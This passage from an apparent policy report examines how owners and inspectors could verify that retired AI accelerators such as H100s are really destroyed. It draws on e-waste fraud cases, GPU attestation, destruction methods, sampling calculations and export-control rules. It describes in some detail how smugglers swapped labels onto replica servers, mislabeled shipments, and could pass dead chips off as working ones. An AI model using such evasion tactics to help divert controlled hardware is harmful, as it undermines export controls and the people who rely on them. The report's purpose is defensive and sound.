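A jury convicted Richter and a vice president, Tor Olson, in December 2012. The judge sentenced Richter to 30 months in prison and Olson to 14, and fined the company $4.5 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Executive Recycling Company And Executives Sentenced For Fraud And International Environmental Crimes* (2013). The appeals court reversed the fraud and smuggling convictions because a state employee had told the jury that reused tubes counted as waste without explaining the basis for that opinion. It upheld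 Richter's conviction for obstruction of justice. Both men then pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud. The final sentences were 22 months for Richter and six for Olson, according to Staub's *Notorious ’60 Minutes’ e-scrap executives re-sentenced* (2017).

McHugh ruled that the customers had paid for complete, lawful destruction in the United States and had not received it, which was enough for fraud. The defendants had argued that the customers lost nothing because the equipment taken away was worthless to them, but McHugh rejected this. By this reasoning, prosecutors could charge a contractor with fraud for promising to shred accelerators and then selling them, without having to prove that the chips reached a forbidden buyer.

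Total Reclaim, in Seattle, was the largest electronics recycler in the Northwest. Its owners, Craig Lorch and Jeff Zirkle, signed a public pledge not to let hazardous electronic waste go to developing countries. Between 2008 and 2015 they sent at least 8.3 million pounds of flat-screen monitors containing mercury to Hong Kong, according to the Department of Justice's *Owners of Northwest’s Largest Electronics Recycling Firm Sentenced to Prison*. Proper disposal would have cost about $2.6 million. The Alpena News' *Future of NW e-recycler unclear after fraud sentences* (2019) adds that the monitors filled 430 shipping containers and reached Hong Kong through another business. Laborers there smashed them apart with no protection from the mercury.

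Lorch and Zirkle falsified documents to deceive customers and auditors, and stored monitors awaiting shipment at an undisclosed site. The Basel Action Network caught them by hiding GPS trackers in two broken monitors and leaving them for recycling in Portland, Oregon. When the group told the two owners what it had found, they altered hundreds of shipping records. In April 2019 a judge sentenced each of them to 28 months in prison, and they agreed to pay $945,663 in restitution.

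Ordinary inspections had missed all of this. Washington State's inspectors visited in March 2016 and noted open buckets of oil and a badly labeled trash can, according to *NW E-Cycle Programs Tested By Electronic Waste Exports* (Schick and Profita, 2016). Earlier visits by Oregon, Washington and e-Stewards inspectors hadn't detected the exports either. Recyclers reported bulk weight to the states, and nobody tracked individual devices. The manager of Washington's program said that numbering every item "would be very expensive", which is a reasonable objection for an old monitor but not for an H100.

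### Four ways a certificate can fail

A certificate may be false. In January 2020 Apple sued GEEP, a Canadian recycler it had hired to destroy used devices. The contract required certificates of destruction, according to Resource Recycling. Apple had recorded the serial numbers of nearly 577,000 iPhones, iPads and watches it shipped to GEEP from 2015 to 2017. It later checked those numbers against mobile networks and found about 18% of the devices still in use, The Logic reported. Apple also alleged that its auditors had found devices moving into parts of the warehouse that the cameras didn't cover. These are claims in a lawsuit, and GEEP denied them, according to MyJoyOnline. If Apple is right, any certificates for those devices were false, and Apple could show this only because it had kept its own list of serial numbers.

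A contractor can also destroy equipment and then list the wrong items. In 2017 Triple Crown gave Morgan Stanley a certificate for 61 servers from an office in New Jersey. The bank's rules required a separate entry for each of the 244 drives inside, so it asked for a new certificate, but the serial numbers on the new one didn't match its records. Each drive had several serial numbers, and the two companies had recorded different ones. Because the drives no longer existed, the bank had to get information from the manufacturers to confirm that the listed drives had been its own. Until then, it couldn't tell whether the mismatch was a clerical mix-up or a substitution. An operator and a contractor could avoid this problem with accelerators by agreeing in advance which number to record.

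The evidence for the bank's backup tapes is less reassuring. Triple Crown delivered about 8,000 of them to AnythingIT without the bank's knowledge. When the bank asked about them in January 2018, AnythingIT replied by email that it had sent the load for incineration in June 2016, but under a different lot number from the one the bank gave. That email is the bank's only evidence that the tapes were destroyed.

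Other certificates are accurate but concern something short of destruction, such as wiping or a change of owner. AnythingIT's certificates of indemnification were of this kind. A certificate that the Canadian recycler Greentec (2026) issued in August is partly of this kind too. It lists 140 pounds of hard drives, along with wires, power supplies and scrap plastic. A general statement underneath covers recovering reusable devices, erasing data and shredding drives that couldn't be reused. All of this may be true, but a reader can't tell how many drives Greentec shredded, or which ones.

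Finally, a contractor may issue a certificate before doing the work, for example when it collects the equipment. None of these cases clearly involves an early certificate of destruction, although AnythingIT issued its documents after receiving the drives and before selling them. An early certificate is hard to detect because it becomes true if the contractor does the work later. Morgan Stanley had a sensible rule to limit this risk for backup tapes. A contractor had to destroy them within 24 hours of receiving them, and the bank was supposed to check a random sample of the remains. But the bank didn't follow the rule for any of the 40,000 tapes that Triple Crown handled. An accelerator owner could set a similar deadline and pay only after receiving the shredder's start and end times.

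### Cases from 2025 and 2026

The SEC has relied on false certification. SEC OIG (2026), the agency's inspector general, describes a chief executive who allegedly invented a company that claimed to audit data centers. He drafted letters in its name giving his own data center the highest possible rating for reliability and security, and obtained an SEC contract worth $10.7 million this way. Five years later, an employee sent the SEC an updated letter on his instructions. A grand jury indicted the executive in 2024, and the case led to a deferred prosecution agreement in January 2026. The letters didn't concern disposal, but a destruction certificate from an invented independent witness could fool a customer in the same way.

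In June 2026 the medical waste company Stericycle agreed to pay $56 million over its handling of prescription drugs. According to Quinn (2026), in *Stericycle to pay $56M in DOJ settlement over handling of prescriptions*, federal agencies accused it of improperly transporting and storing thousands of pills between 2015 and 2020, which led to thefts that it failed to report. The alleged failures happened before the pills reached an incinerator. Pills are a fairly good comparison for accelerators because both are small, valuable to the wrong buyer and legally restricted.

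No court or regulator appears to have dealt with a false destruction certificate for an AI accelerator. The known criminal cases involving accelerators are about smuggling. Fortune (2026) describes a growing list of them, including one from March 2026 in which three people were accused of conspiring to break export controls. In a 2025 case, the Department of Justice alleged that workers in US warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels on GPUs with those of a fake company, "SANDKYAN", and prepared the GPUs for export. The shipping papers allegedly described the GPUs as generic computer parts.

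That is only weak evidence that such certificates are accurate. Operators have so far retired few of the most powerful chips, and a false certificate for one would be unusually hard to discover. The consultant in Oklahoma knew whom to email because the drives contained Morgan Stanley's data. Someone who buys a used H100 finds no customer data on it and has no reason to suspect that a contractor certified its destruction.

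The chance of a complaint also depends on how many items are wrongly sold. If each one has a one in 1,000 chance of leading to a complaint, the chance of at least one complaint is about 63% for 1,000 hard drives, but about 3% for the 32 accelerators from one rack. The true figure for the accelerators could be much lower.

### How often certificates are wrong

The exposed cases show that certificates and contractors' reports can be badly wrong, but not how often. They became public because a buyer complained, a television crew investigated, an activist hid a tracker or a customer checked serial numbers. They don't include frauds that nobody noticed or the many jobs that contractors did properly.

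A few figures bear on the rate, though none comes from a random sample of certificates:

| Evidence | Result | Why it isn't a general error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's check of devices sent to GEEP | About 18% still active | One contractor, and an allegation; devices without a cellular connection would not show up |
| Morgan Stanley's branch office devices | 4 missing after about 500 retirements in 2019, then 38 more in a wider inventory | Counts missing devices, for which the bank had not kept certificates |
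| Basel Action Network's trackers | About a third of 200 devices exported | Included charity drop-offs, and an export doesn't prove that a certificate was false |

The Morgan Stanley figures are perhaps the most useful for an ordinary owner, because they come from an inventory and not from a suspected fraud. Four missing devices out of 500 would be a loss rate of 0.8%. Paben attributes the other 38 to the same project, which would raise the rate to 8.4%, but according to the SEC's order, the second inventory also covered devices retired before 2019. An owner with racks of 32 accelerators would lose about one for every four racks at the lower rate and nearly three per rack at the higher one. A careful owner would presumably lose a smaller share, because accelerators are worth far more than old branch office equipment.

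The industry could directly measure how often certificates are wrong. If an independent body watched 300 randomly chosen destruction jobs and every one matched its certificate, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of certificates were wrong. Contractors would behave better with someone watching, so hidden trackers and later searches for serial numbers would be better tests. Apple's search was easy because a phone has to connect to a carrier's network, but an accelerator can work for years in a private data center without connecting to anything outside it.

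### Were the worst firms unqualified?

Certified contractors can reply that these scandals mostly involved firms that no careful customer would have hired. Some now mention Morgan Stanley's experience in their marketing, according to Paben, and it does support their argument. The e-waste firm tracked the equipment and issued certificates, and the sales of unwiped drives began after the mover stopped using that firm. The firm's certificate for another 32,000 backup tapes left out the method of destruction, but the firm did shred them.

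Brian Brundage, the owner of Intercon Solutions, told customers that the company would recycle their equipment responsibly, but thousands of tons of it went to landfills or buyers between 2005 and 2016. He was sentenced to three years in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Recycling Executive Sentenced to 3 Years in Prison* (2019). According to Basel Action Network's *Puckett statement on Brundage plea* (2018), the organization refused Intercon e-Stewards certification in 2011, publicly explained why, and was then sued for defamation. A customer who insisted on that certification would have avoided Intercon for the last five years of the fraud.

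The Executive Recycling case offers little evidence either way about whether a certificate shows that equipment was destroyed. The company was registered with Colorado as a handler of certain hazardous wastes, but the exports in the case took place before the e-Stewards certification program began in 2009.

Total Reclaim is the main problem for the industry's argument. It had held e-Stewards certification since 2012, according to *Processor with deep ties to e-Stewards loses certification* (Elliott, 2016), and Lorch often appeared in the media alongside e-Stewards to promote responsible recycling. The company had been exporting monitors for about four years when it was certified, and it continued for about three more. It lost its certification only in 2016, after the trackers had exposed it. Its later expulsion wouldn't have helped a customer choosing a recycler in 2013, when it was still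 certified.

The e-Stewards program deserves some credit because the Basel Action Network, which founded it, also planted the trackers. Jim Puckett, who runs the network, told OPB that "any program can be cheated on". Hiring a certified firm therefore seems to reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

Certified firms would also have more incentive to cheat with accelerators than with monitors. Total Reclaim's owners filled 430 shipping containers with monitors to avoid about $2.6 million in recycling costs. A firm could make the same amount by selling 141 used H100s, from fewer than five racks, at $18,500 each.

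## Can destruction be tied to an individual chip?

To sell 141 H100s it had promised to shred, a firm would have to shred something else in their place or rely on the customer not to check. For every chip on the list, the customer would have to check that the item at the shredder is that chip, that it can't compute afterwards, and that nobody removed a usable part first. An ordinary certificate covers all of this in one line. The best identity checks need a working chip, but many retired chips no longer work.

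### What identifies an accelerator

Nvidia prints a serial number and a bar code on every GPU. On a card, the label is on the rear plate near the mounting bracket (Nvidia, 2023). Anyone with a scanner can read it, even if the chip no longer works. But a matching serial number shows only that the object carries the right label.

The board also stores its serial number electronically. A technician can read it through the server's management controller or with nvidia-smi, Nvidia's monitoring program. If the stored number differs from the printed one, someone may have moved the label. But the number identifies the board, and Nvidia warns that several GPUs on one board may share it. A well-equipped repair shop can also move a chip package from one board to another.

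Nvidia-smi reports two identifiers for the GPU itself: a UUID, which appears on no physical label, and a 64-bit per-device identifier. An operator has to record both while the chip still works, because scanning bar codes will miss them. The inspector sees them as text on a screen, which an owner who controls the computer can change.

Attestation makes a GPU's identity much harder to fake. Nvidia builds a secret key into each Hopper-generation GPU, such as the H100, and signs a certificate for the matching public key. The inspector's computer sends the GPU a random number, and the GPU returns a signed report containing it, so nobody can reuse an old report. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of Nvidia's system, the report also contains 64 records with fingerprints of components such as firmware. The computer checks the signature, follows a chain of certificates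 back to Nvidia, and compares the fingerprints with Nvidia's reference values.

| Identifier | What a match shows | Does it work on a dead chip? | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed serial number | The right label is on the module | Yes | Anyone |
| Stored serial number | The board is probably the listed one | Usually not | Anyone with a suitable server |
| UUID or per-device identifier | The GPU is probably the listed one | No | Anyone with a suitable server and an earlier record |
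| Attestation | The GPU holding the listed key has just responded | No | Anyone with a suitable server and Nvidia's certificates |

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that a valid signature doesn't reveal where the GPU is. A genuine chip in another building could have produced it. Inspectors therefore need to test the chip in their own server, with no network connection. They would also need Nvidia's help, since even a local verification service such as Intel's gets its reference values and certificate statuses from Nvidia. Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a product that stores this information for isolated sites, but customers need an agreement with Nvidia to use it. Under a treaty, Chinese inspectors would have to trust an American company's certificates.

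Attestation won't cover every retired chip that still runs. Hopper was the first GPU family with the necessary security features, according to *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), so A100s are left out. The standard setup also needs a host processor with matching features. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a remote verifier that checks one signed statement from an Intel processor and another from the GPU.

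Genuine chips can also fail the check. Nvidia repairs some Hopper GPUs by permanently switching off a faulty memory channel, which changes the chip's fingerprints. Older driver versions then report a mismatch. Old chips are more likely to have had such repairs, so inspectors should investigate a mismatch before treating it as evidence of substitution.

Inspectors could compare an A100's history with the owner's logs. Nvidia-smi reports a lifetime count of memory errors, which its reset command can't clear on A100s and newer GPUs. A module with almost no recorded running time is unlikely to have spent four years in a data center. This comparison is weaker evidence than a signature, but it would make a careless substitution easier to notice.

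If a module is dead, an inspector can check only its label and hardware. Removing the heat sink or taking an x-ray can confirm that the package contains a die of the right size, but not which individual die it is.

### The Super Micro case

The smuggling charges against three men affiliated with Super Micro show that a label proves little. Prosecutors allege that co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, Taiwan manager Ruei-Tsang Chang and a broker, Ting-Wei Sun, diverted servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. That company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025.

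According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the men staged thousands of replica servers. They allegedly showed some to Super Micro's auditors in August 2025 and reused them for a Commerce Department inspection. Before that inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes.

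Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, and Liaw has pleaded not guilty, according to *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Chang had not appeared in court by then. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders didn't know about the scheme. In December prosecutors charged another man, Shuwei Shao, according to *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (Department of Justice, 2026).

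If the allegations are true, an inspector who only compared stickers with a list could have approved a warehouse full of replicas. Switching on a few randomly chosen servers would have exposed the replicas, but the inspector has to be the one who chooses the servers. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) says the indictment also accuses Chang of managing auditors' access and arranging for a "friendly" auditor.

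Surveillance cameras recorded the men preparing the replicas. Continuous warehouse footage may therefore be more useful than a short video of the shredding, because any substitution would probably happen before the official recording starts.

A real chip may still be moved after it passes every test. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) mentions a reported case in which a smuggler installed 2,400 AI chips in a Malaysian data center to satisfy inspectors, then shipped them to China. At a disposal site, the inspector would need to keep each chip in view from the identity test until it is destroyed.

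### How much damage is enough?

An H100's die is about 814 square millimeters, and each memory stack beside it is roughly 10 by 11 mm. A crack all the way across the die cuts so much fine wiring that repair is practically impossible.

Lesser damage is harder to judge. Chipmakers routinely sell processors with faulty sections switched off, and H100s keep working after Nvidia disables a bad memory channel. A break at one corner of the die would probably ruin it, but an inspector shouldn't assume so.

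| Method | Die | Memory stacks | Label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crushing in a press | Cracks if the force gets past the heat sink | Some may survive | Usually readable |
| Drilling | Ruined if the drill goes through it | Survive unless drilled | Readable |
| Coarse shredding | Usually breaks | Some may come out whole | Rarely readable |
| Disintegration to 2 mm | Breaks into at least 204 pieces | Break up | Gone |
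| Erasing firmware | Undamaged | Undamaged | Readable |
| Blowing fuses | Loses whatever functions the fuses control | Undamaged, though the chip may lose access to them | Readable |

Drilling is cheap and leaves a hole that an inspector can see, but the operator has to know where the die is. Crushing needs less precision. With either method, one photograph can show a broken die beside a readable serial number. Shredding does more thorough damage but mixes the fragments of many modules, so nobody can tell which chip a fragment came from.

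The best-known size limit comes from the US National Security Agency, which requires approved machines to cut solid-state storage into pieces with no edge longer than 2 mm (NSA, 2020). To qualify, a machine must destroy at least 100 devices in an hour with no more than three jams. In its October 2025 list of approved machines, the NSA keeps the 2 mm limit and warns that some machines can't handle every type of device.

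This limit is meant to protect data, and stopping a processor from computing requires much less damage. The NSA's list of devices includes circuit boards but has no entry for AI accelerators. A module's thick metal heat sink could easily jam a machine built for drives.

No published standard appears to specify how small the pieces of an accelerator must be, or how much damage short of shredding is enough. DIN 66399, a German standard that shredder manufacturers often cite, covers the destruction of data.

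A maximum edge of 10 mm would probably be enough, because it would break an H100's die into at least nine pieces and leave no memory stack intact. The stacks matter because high-bandwidth memory is scarce and subject to US export controls. Refurbishers can't salvage them, but a government short of memory might invest in finding a way. An independent laboratory could test the 10 mm limit by trying to salvage working parts from shredded modules.

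Electronic methods are cheaper but much less convincing. A module with erased firmware won't start, but someone with the right equipment may be able to restore it. Fuses are better because blowing one permanently changes the chip. Nvidia already uses them to disable memory channels, so it could perhaps build a command that disables the whole processor. It doesn't appear to offer one, and an inspector would need a way to tell a chip that had run the command from one that wasn't responding for another reason.

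CNAS describes another option, offline licensing, in which a chip slows down or stops unless it has a current license. An owner could retire a chip by letting its license expire. But CNAS also warns that commercial security features usually aren't designed to resist well-funded attackers with physical access to the hardware. A smuggler who obtained expired chips would have plenty of time to try to bypass the licensing.

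### Catching missing parts

Someone can remove the processor package from a module and leave the right label on a broken board. The simplest check is to take off the heat sink and look. If the die and all the memory stacks are present, the witness can photograph them and then watch the operator crush the module immediately.

It also helps if the contractor weighs modules one at a time. If a module weighs 1.5 kg and its package 100 g, removing the package would reduce the module's weight by nearly 7%, which any workshop scale would detect. It would reduce the total weight of a rack's 32 modules by only 0.2%, which few people would question. A second weighing after shredding can reveal that someone took modules out between the scale and the shredder. However, weight can't identify a chip, and a replica can be made of heavier material.

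Retained fragments let a second inspector check the first one's work. A sealed sample can confirm that the shredder met its size limit and that the batch contained silicon dies. A label fragment is less useful because it doesn't show that the chip itself was shredded.

Remote video costs less than sending an inspector, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that it is easier to stage and that AI can now generate a false feed. An inspector watching remotely could make faking harder by choosing which module the operator picks up next and asking for unexpected camera angles. An inspector in the room can notice a side door or a second pallet off camera. For lots worth millions of dollars, sending one seems sensible.

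### What revoking a chip's key would do

Nvidia could add a check after destruction by revoking the certificate for the chip's key. It already runs a service that reports whether a device's certificate is good, revoked or unknown. In the example in Nvidia's *API Documentation*, each answer is valid for one day. If a contractor reported an H100 destroyed but it was resold after Nvidia revoked its certificate, any buyer who ran an attestation check would discover the revocation within about a day.

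A chip would still work after its certificate was revoked. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that a user who finds a revoked certificate stop using the device and get a replacement, but nothing forces the user to do so. Revocation would make a diverted chip harder to sell to careful customers, such as a hospital that rents GPUs and wants proof that they are secure, but it would not affect a buyer who runs the chip in a private data center and never checks its certificate.

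Each request to Nvidia's status service identifies a certificate, so a request about a supposedly destroyed chip would give Nvidia good reason to investigate. This would miss A100s and sites that store certificate statuses locally. Nvidia would also have to be careful about whose destruction reports it accepted, because a false report could reduce the value of a chip that someone had bought honestly.

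Location checks, which estimate a chip's distance from a trusted server by how quickly it replies, could help in the same way. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software version would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. A reply from a chip that a contractor had certified as destroyed would be strong evidence of fraud, but the lack of a reply would not show that the chip had been destroyed, because a stolen chip can stay offline.

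Future equipment may complicate revocation. Some components in Nvidia's GB200 switch systems keep their identity keys in a separate security chip, according to Nvidia's *Switch System Attestation View*. If an accelerator used this arrangement, destroying the security chip would end the accelerator's identity but leave its processor undamaged. A destruction procedure would have to specify both the security chip and the processor.

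### How many modules to test

Running an attestation check on every module in a large lot would be slow, so inspectors would probably test a random sample. Suppose an owner delivers *N* modules, of which *k* are substitutes, and the inspector tests *n*. The chance that the sample misses one particular substitute is (*N* − *n*)/*N*. If it does, the chance that it also misses the next is (*N* − *n* − 1)/(*N* − 1), which is almost the same. Multiplying *k* of these together gives the chance of missing them all, so the chance of finding at least one is approximately

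1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)ᵏ

With 10,000 modules, 100 substitutes and 300 tests, this is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. To find the number of tests needed for 95% confidence, set the chance of missing every substitute to 0.05 and solve for *n*:

*n* = *N* × (1 − 0.05^(1/*k*))

For 10 substitutes, 0.05^(1/10) is about 0.741, so the inspector needs to test about 26% of the lot, or roughly 2,600 modules.

| Substitutes among 10,000 modules | Tests for a 95% chance of finding one | Resale value of the diverted H100s |
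|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 300 | $1.85 million |
| 32 (one rack) | About 900 | $592,000 |
| 10 | About 2,600 | $185,000 |
| 1 | 9,500 | $18,500 |

Sampling can therefore catch large thefts with relatively few tests, but it often misses small ones. If the main worry is that someone will assemble a large hidden cluster, 300 tests per lot may be acceptable. But a cheat could take ten modules from each of many lots. Testing at that rate has about a 26% chance of detecting the theft from any one lot, and about a 95% chance of detecting at least one theft across ten lots.

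The calculation assumes that the inspector chooses modules at random after the whole lot has arrived, that nobody can swap modules afterwards, and that the test detects every substitute. If the test detected only 80% of them, 300 tests would find at least one of 100 substitutes about 91% of the time. The inspector must still count the modules against the original inventory.

Dead modules cause a bigger problem. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 don't start, and the 100 substitutes are all among them. A sample of 300 would include about 15 dead modules, of which about three would be substitutes. Trying to start them wouldn't distinguish the substitutes from the genuine dead modules. Inspectors should therefore treat dead modules as a separate lot and open all 500. That would expose empty packages and crude replicas, but not a genuine, broken H100 carrying another module's label.

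### A procedure and its cost

An owner and an independent inspector could combine these checks as follows:

1. Before removing the modules from their servers, the operator records each one's serial number, UUID and error history, plus a signed attestation report if the chip can produce one.
2. The inspector counts the modules on arrival, scans every label and compares the results with the operator's list.
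3. The inspector tests a random sample on an isolated server and sets aside any modules that don't start.
4. A technician removes every heat sink while the inspector checks that the die and memory stacks are present.
5. The technician crushes or drills each module through the die, and the inspector photographs the damage beside the serial number.
6. The contractor shreds the broken modules, weighs the output and seals a sample of the fragments.
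7. The inspector signs the certificate, and Nvidia revokes the keys.

Crushing before shredding is what connects the destruction to a serial number. Shredding then deals with any memory stacks that survived the press.

The labor for 10,000 H100s might look like this if a technician and an inspector are present throughout. The $150 hourly rate is based on CNAS's estimate that a government employee costs $300,000 a year.

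| Task | Assumption | Person-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing 300 modules | Eight at a time, one hour per load | 76 | $11,400 |
| Opening, photographing and crushing all modules | Five minutes each | 1,667 | $250,000 |
| Shredding | 60 modules an hour | 333 | $50,000 |
| Total | | 2,076 | About $311,000 |

The shredding speed is based on an SEM disintegrator, which can shred up to 60 solid-state drives an hour in their cases or 500 without them. Accelerators without heat sinks might shred faster or slower than the drives. Equipment, secure transport and the initial inventory could easily double the total, to about $60 per module. Testing 2,600 modules instead of 300 would add roughly $9 per module.

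At $60 per module, the checks would cost about 0.3% of an H100's second-hand price, but as much as the full second-hand price of a V100. Destroying working H100s instead of selling them would cost much more than the checks, at $185 million for 10,000 chips. A single rack would be simple to check, because an inspector could test all 32 modules in four loads instead of sampling.

Some contractors already have some of the equipment needed. EPC, an IT asset disposition company in St. Louis, brings disintegrators to customers' sites and shreds solid-state drives into pieces smaller than 2 mm, according to Recycling Today. Tying destruction to an individual chip would also require an independent inspector, an agreed standard for damage and Nvidia's cooperation.

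The weakest step is identifying modules that no longer start. An owner could collect broken H100s, relabel them as working ones and have the inspector watch their destruction, then sell the working chips. The operator's records from before removal would help, because inspectors could ask why a module that passed attestation last week no longer starts. There may be no such record for a chip that failed two years earlier. Operators could save a signed report every month while a chip is running and report failures immediately, so that inspectors would at least know when each chip reportedly failed. Nvidia may also be able to identify some dead chips with its own diagnostic equipment, but it would have to offer that as a service to inspectors.

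## Do exports of scrap electronics carry usable accelerators abroad?

Owners are most likely to scrap the modules that no longer start, and much American scrap goes abroad. An inspector at a shredder never sees the modules that leave in containers of mixed circuit boards, and a repair shop might get some of them working again. No published study appears to have looked for AI accelerators in such shipments or found any. Most of the evidence comes from people who track toxic waste and from an older trade in ordinary chips salvaged from discarded boards.

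### From recycler to broker to port

A recycler removes what it can sell from old equipment and may pass the rest to a broker. *The U.S is drowning Southeast Asia in a ‘hidden tsunami’* (Ghosal, 2025) reports that brokers typically send the material to companies in developing countries rather than recycle it themselves. Jim Puckett of the Basel Action Network told Snowden (2025), in *BAN report links brokers to surge in US e-scrap exports*, that their work is "basically packing and shipping".

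Mixed loads are hard to inspect. Basel Action Network's *Operation Can Opener FAQ* urges customs officers to search entire containers, because traders often hide illegal waste at the end farthest from the doors.

Customs declarations don't help much either. Exporters declare goods under the Harmonized System, a set of customs codes that nearly all countries use. ITU's *Transboundary Movement of E-waste* (2017) pointed out that the codes did not separate new electronics from used ones. A 2022 revision gave electronic waste its own heading, but a working used server normally has the same code as a new one. A dishonest exporter can also use the code for different goods. According to the Basel Action Network, brokers often declare loads as "unwrought aluminum", "scrap metal" or "new electronics". The Star's *Fire unveils e-waste falsely declared as tin ore, says AKPS* (2026) describes a container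 declared as tin ore that caught fire in Malaysia in July 2026 and turned out to hold e-waste.

*Transboundary movements of used and waste electronic and electrical equipment* relied on differences in average price to identify used or waste goods in European trade records. For a few products, such as desktops, laptops and refrigerators, it estimated that such exports rose from 5,000 tonnes in 2008 to 10,000 in 2013. The method can trace only whole units, so it would miss accelerators in a load of loose boards. Many of the records also contained errors.

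### When used equipment counts as waste

The Basel Convention controlled only hazardous e-waste until January 1, 2025, when it was extended to nearly all e-waste. EPA's *New International Requirements for Electrical and Electronic Waste* lists three categories: whole equipment, components such as circuit boards, and the fragments left after shredding or dismantling. An exporting country that has joined the treaty must get written consent from the importing country and any country the shipment passes through. Some sorted materials are exempt because they have their own entries in the treaty. A bale of clean aluminum heat sinks might therefore be exported without consent, while the circuit boards from the same servers would need it.

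The United States has never ratified the treaty, so members can't trade controlled waste with it without a separate agreement. It has one with the other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that covers trade in both directions. Its agreements with Malaysia, the Philippines and Costa Rica allow those countries to send hazardous waste to the United States, but not the reverse.

American law is much looser. According to the EPA, US waste law doesn't regulate exports of non-hazardous e-waste, and it exempts shredded circuit boards sent for genuine recycling. Snowden reports that only a few categories, such as cathode ray tubes and certain batteries, need the receiving country's consent before export. A broker in California can therefore legally export a load that is illegal for the Malaysian buyer to import.

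The Basel Convention leaves each country to decide when used equipment becomes waste. According to its official FAQ, some countries treat equipment sent abroad for failure analysis, repair or refurbishment as waste, while others don't. A broken H100 sent for repair could therefore be an ordinary import in one country and illegal waste in another. This also gives exporters an excuse for shipping scrap, since almost any broken device could in principle be sent for repair.

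### Import bans in China, Malaysia and elsewhere

China announced a ban on many kinds of foreign waste in 2017 and stopped importing solid waste altogether in 2021. According to Ghosal, many Chinese recycling businesses then moved to Southeast Asia and used family and business ties to get permits. Puckett told American Recycler that the campaign against exports had become "whack-a-mole" as the trade moved from mainland China to Hong Kong and then to Southeast Asia.

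Malaysia became the main destination for American e-waste. In 2024 it raised the maximum fine for illegal imports to 10 million ringgit, about $2.4 million. On February 4, 2026, a government task force announced a complete ban with immediate effect, according to Bernama's *E-Waste Imports Fully Banned Effective Today* (2026). *Malaysia bans e-waste imports* (2026) reports that the environment department can no longer exempt certain imports. The customs order that put the ban into law took effect on April 1, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Malaysia*. The US International Trade Administration's *Malaysia Waste Import Policy and Restrictions* advises American exporters that they can no longer send e-waste there under any circumstances, and that the ban includes used electronics and components sent for recycling or disposal.

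Shipments have continued. Thailand seized 238 tons of American e-waste at Bangkok's port in May 2025. In April 2026 Malaysian customs seized five containers of e-waste worth 3.09 million ringgit at Port Klang, according to The Star's *Pahang Customs foils bid to smuggle over RM3mil worth of e-waste* (2026). The Star's *Groups urge inspection, seizure of suspected e-waste shipment from Batam* (2026) reports that in September environmental groups asked the authorities to stop three more containers due from the Indonesian island of Batam. The Basel Action Network has also followed containers to Indonesia, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates, and says all three have bans. Bangladesh, another member of the treaty, now imports more e-waste than it exports, according to Eco-Business' *Bangladesh’s e-waste burden grows as illegal imports surge*.

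The bans could slow the trade without making accelerators easier to find. If brokers respond by disguising more of their loads, customs records will become even less useful.

### Does a broken accelerator still need an export licence?

Calling an accelerator scrap doesn't exempt it from US export controls. Under BIS's *Item interpretations*, anyone exporting parts or equipment as scrap should describe them in enough detail to identify the proper export control number, so "mixed electronic scrap" would not be enough. For an H100, that number is 3A090, the entry for powerful AI chips.

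Entry 3A090 classifies chips by two measures of performance, neither of which changes when a chip stops working. The first is total processing performance. Under a technical note, exporters calculate it from the highest speed theoretically possible, which is taken to be the highest figure in the manufacturer's literature. An H100 scores about 15,800, more than three times the licensing threshold of 4,800. The second is performance density, which BIS defines as total processing performance divided by the area of the die. Even if BIS counted only the parts that still worked, an H100 could lose two-thirds of its computing units and remain above 4,800.

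BIS has no published test for when a broken chip stops counting as a chip. It does have one for former military items, which count as scrap if they have been mangled, crushed or cut until nobody could restore them to their original identity. Under a similar test, a cracked die would probably count as scrap, but a module with erased firmware would not. An exporter with a damaged accelerator could ask BIS for a ruling before shipping it.

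The waste rules and the chip controls treat the same module very differently:

| Condition of an H100 leaving the United States | Under the Basel Convention | Under US export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Works, sold for reuse | Usually a product, not waste | Controlled |
| Dead, sent for repair | Waste in some countries only | Apparently still controlled |
| Dead, sold whole as scrap | Waste, which most countries outside the OECD can't accept from the United States | Apparently still controlled |
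| Crushed or shredded | Still waste, unless sorted into an exempt material such as clean metal | Probably not controlled |

Crushing accelerators therefore makes them safer to export under BIS rules but harder to export under the waste rules.

Whether a shipment of controlled hardware needs a licence depends on the destination and the buyer, and a sale to Malaysia may not need one. But the controls also cover re-exports, meaning shipments from one foreign country to another. Someone who finds a working H100 in a Malaysian scrapyard may never have heard of BIS, but still needs its permission to send the chip to China.

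The 1996 interpretation on scrap lets a customs officer ask for proof that a bulk shipment of "parts" isn't really scrap. To enforce the rules on accelerators, the officer would instead need to ask whether a shipment declared as scrap contains usable ones.

### What the GPS trackers showed

The Basel Action Network hid trackers in discarded printers and monitors and left the devices at American recyclers, charities and take-back programs. It followed 205 devices between July 2014 and February 2016, and 69 of them left the country, according to Fortune (2016). Most of the exported devices went to Asia, where the group's investigators visited some of the sites. The group worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and MIT Senseable City Lab's *Tracking E-Waste Across the World* describes the project.

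The group chose the 205 devices and where to leave them, so they weren't a random sample. If they had been, the true export rate would probably lie between 27% and 40%. The trackers are still good evidence that exports were common.

Tracker studies provide much less evidence about accelerators. A recycler might want to export an old monitor because recycling it properly costs money, but would want to sell a working accelerator. A tracker also can't show whether anyone repaired the device at its destination or broke it up for metal.

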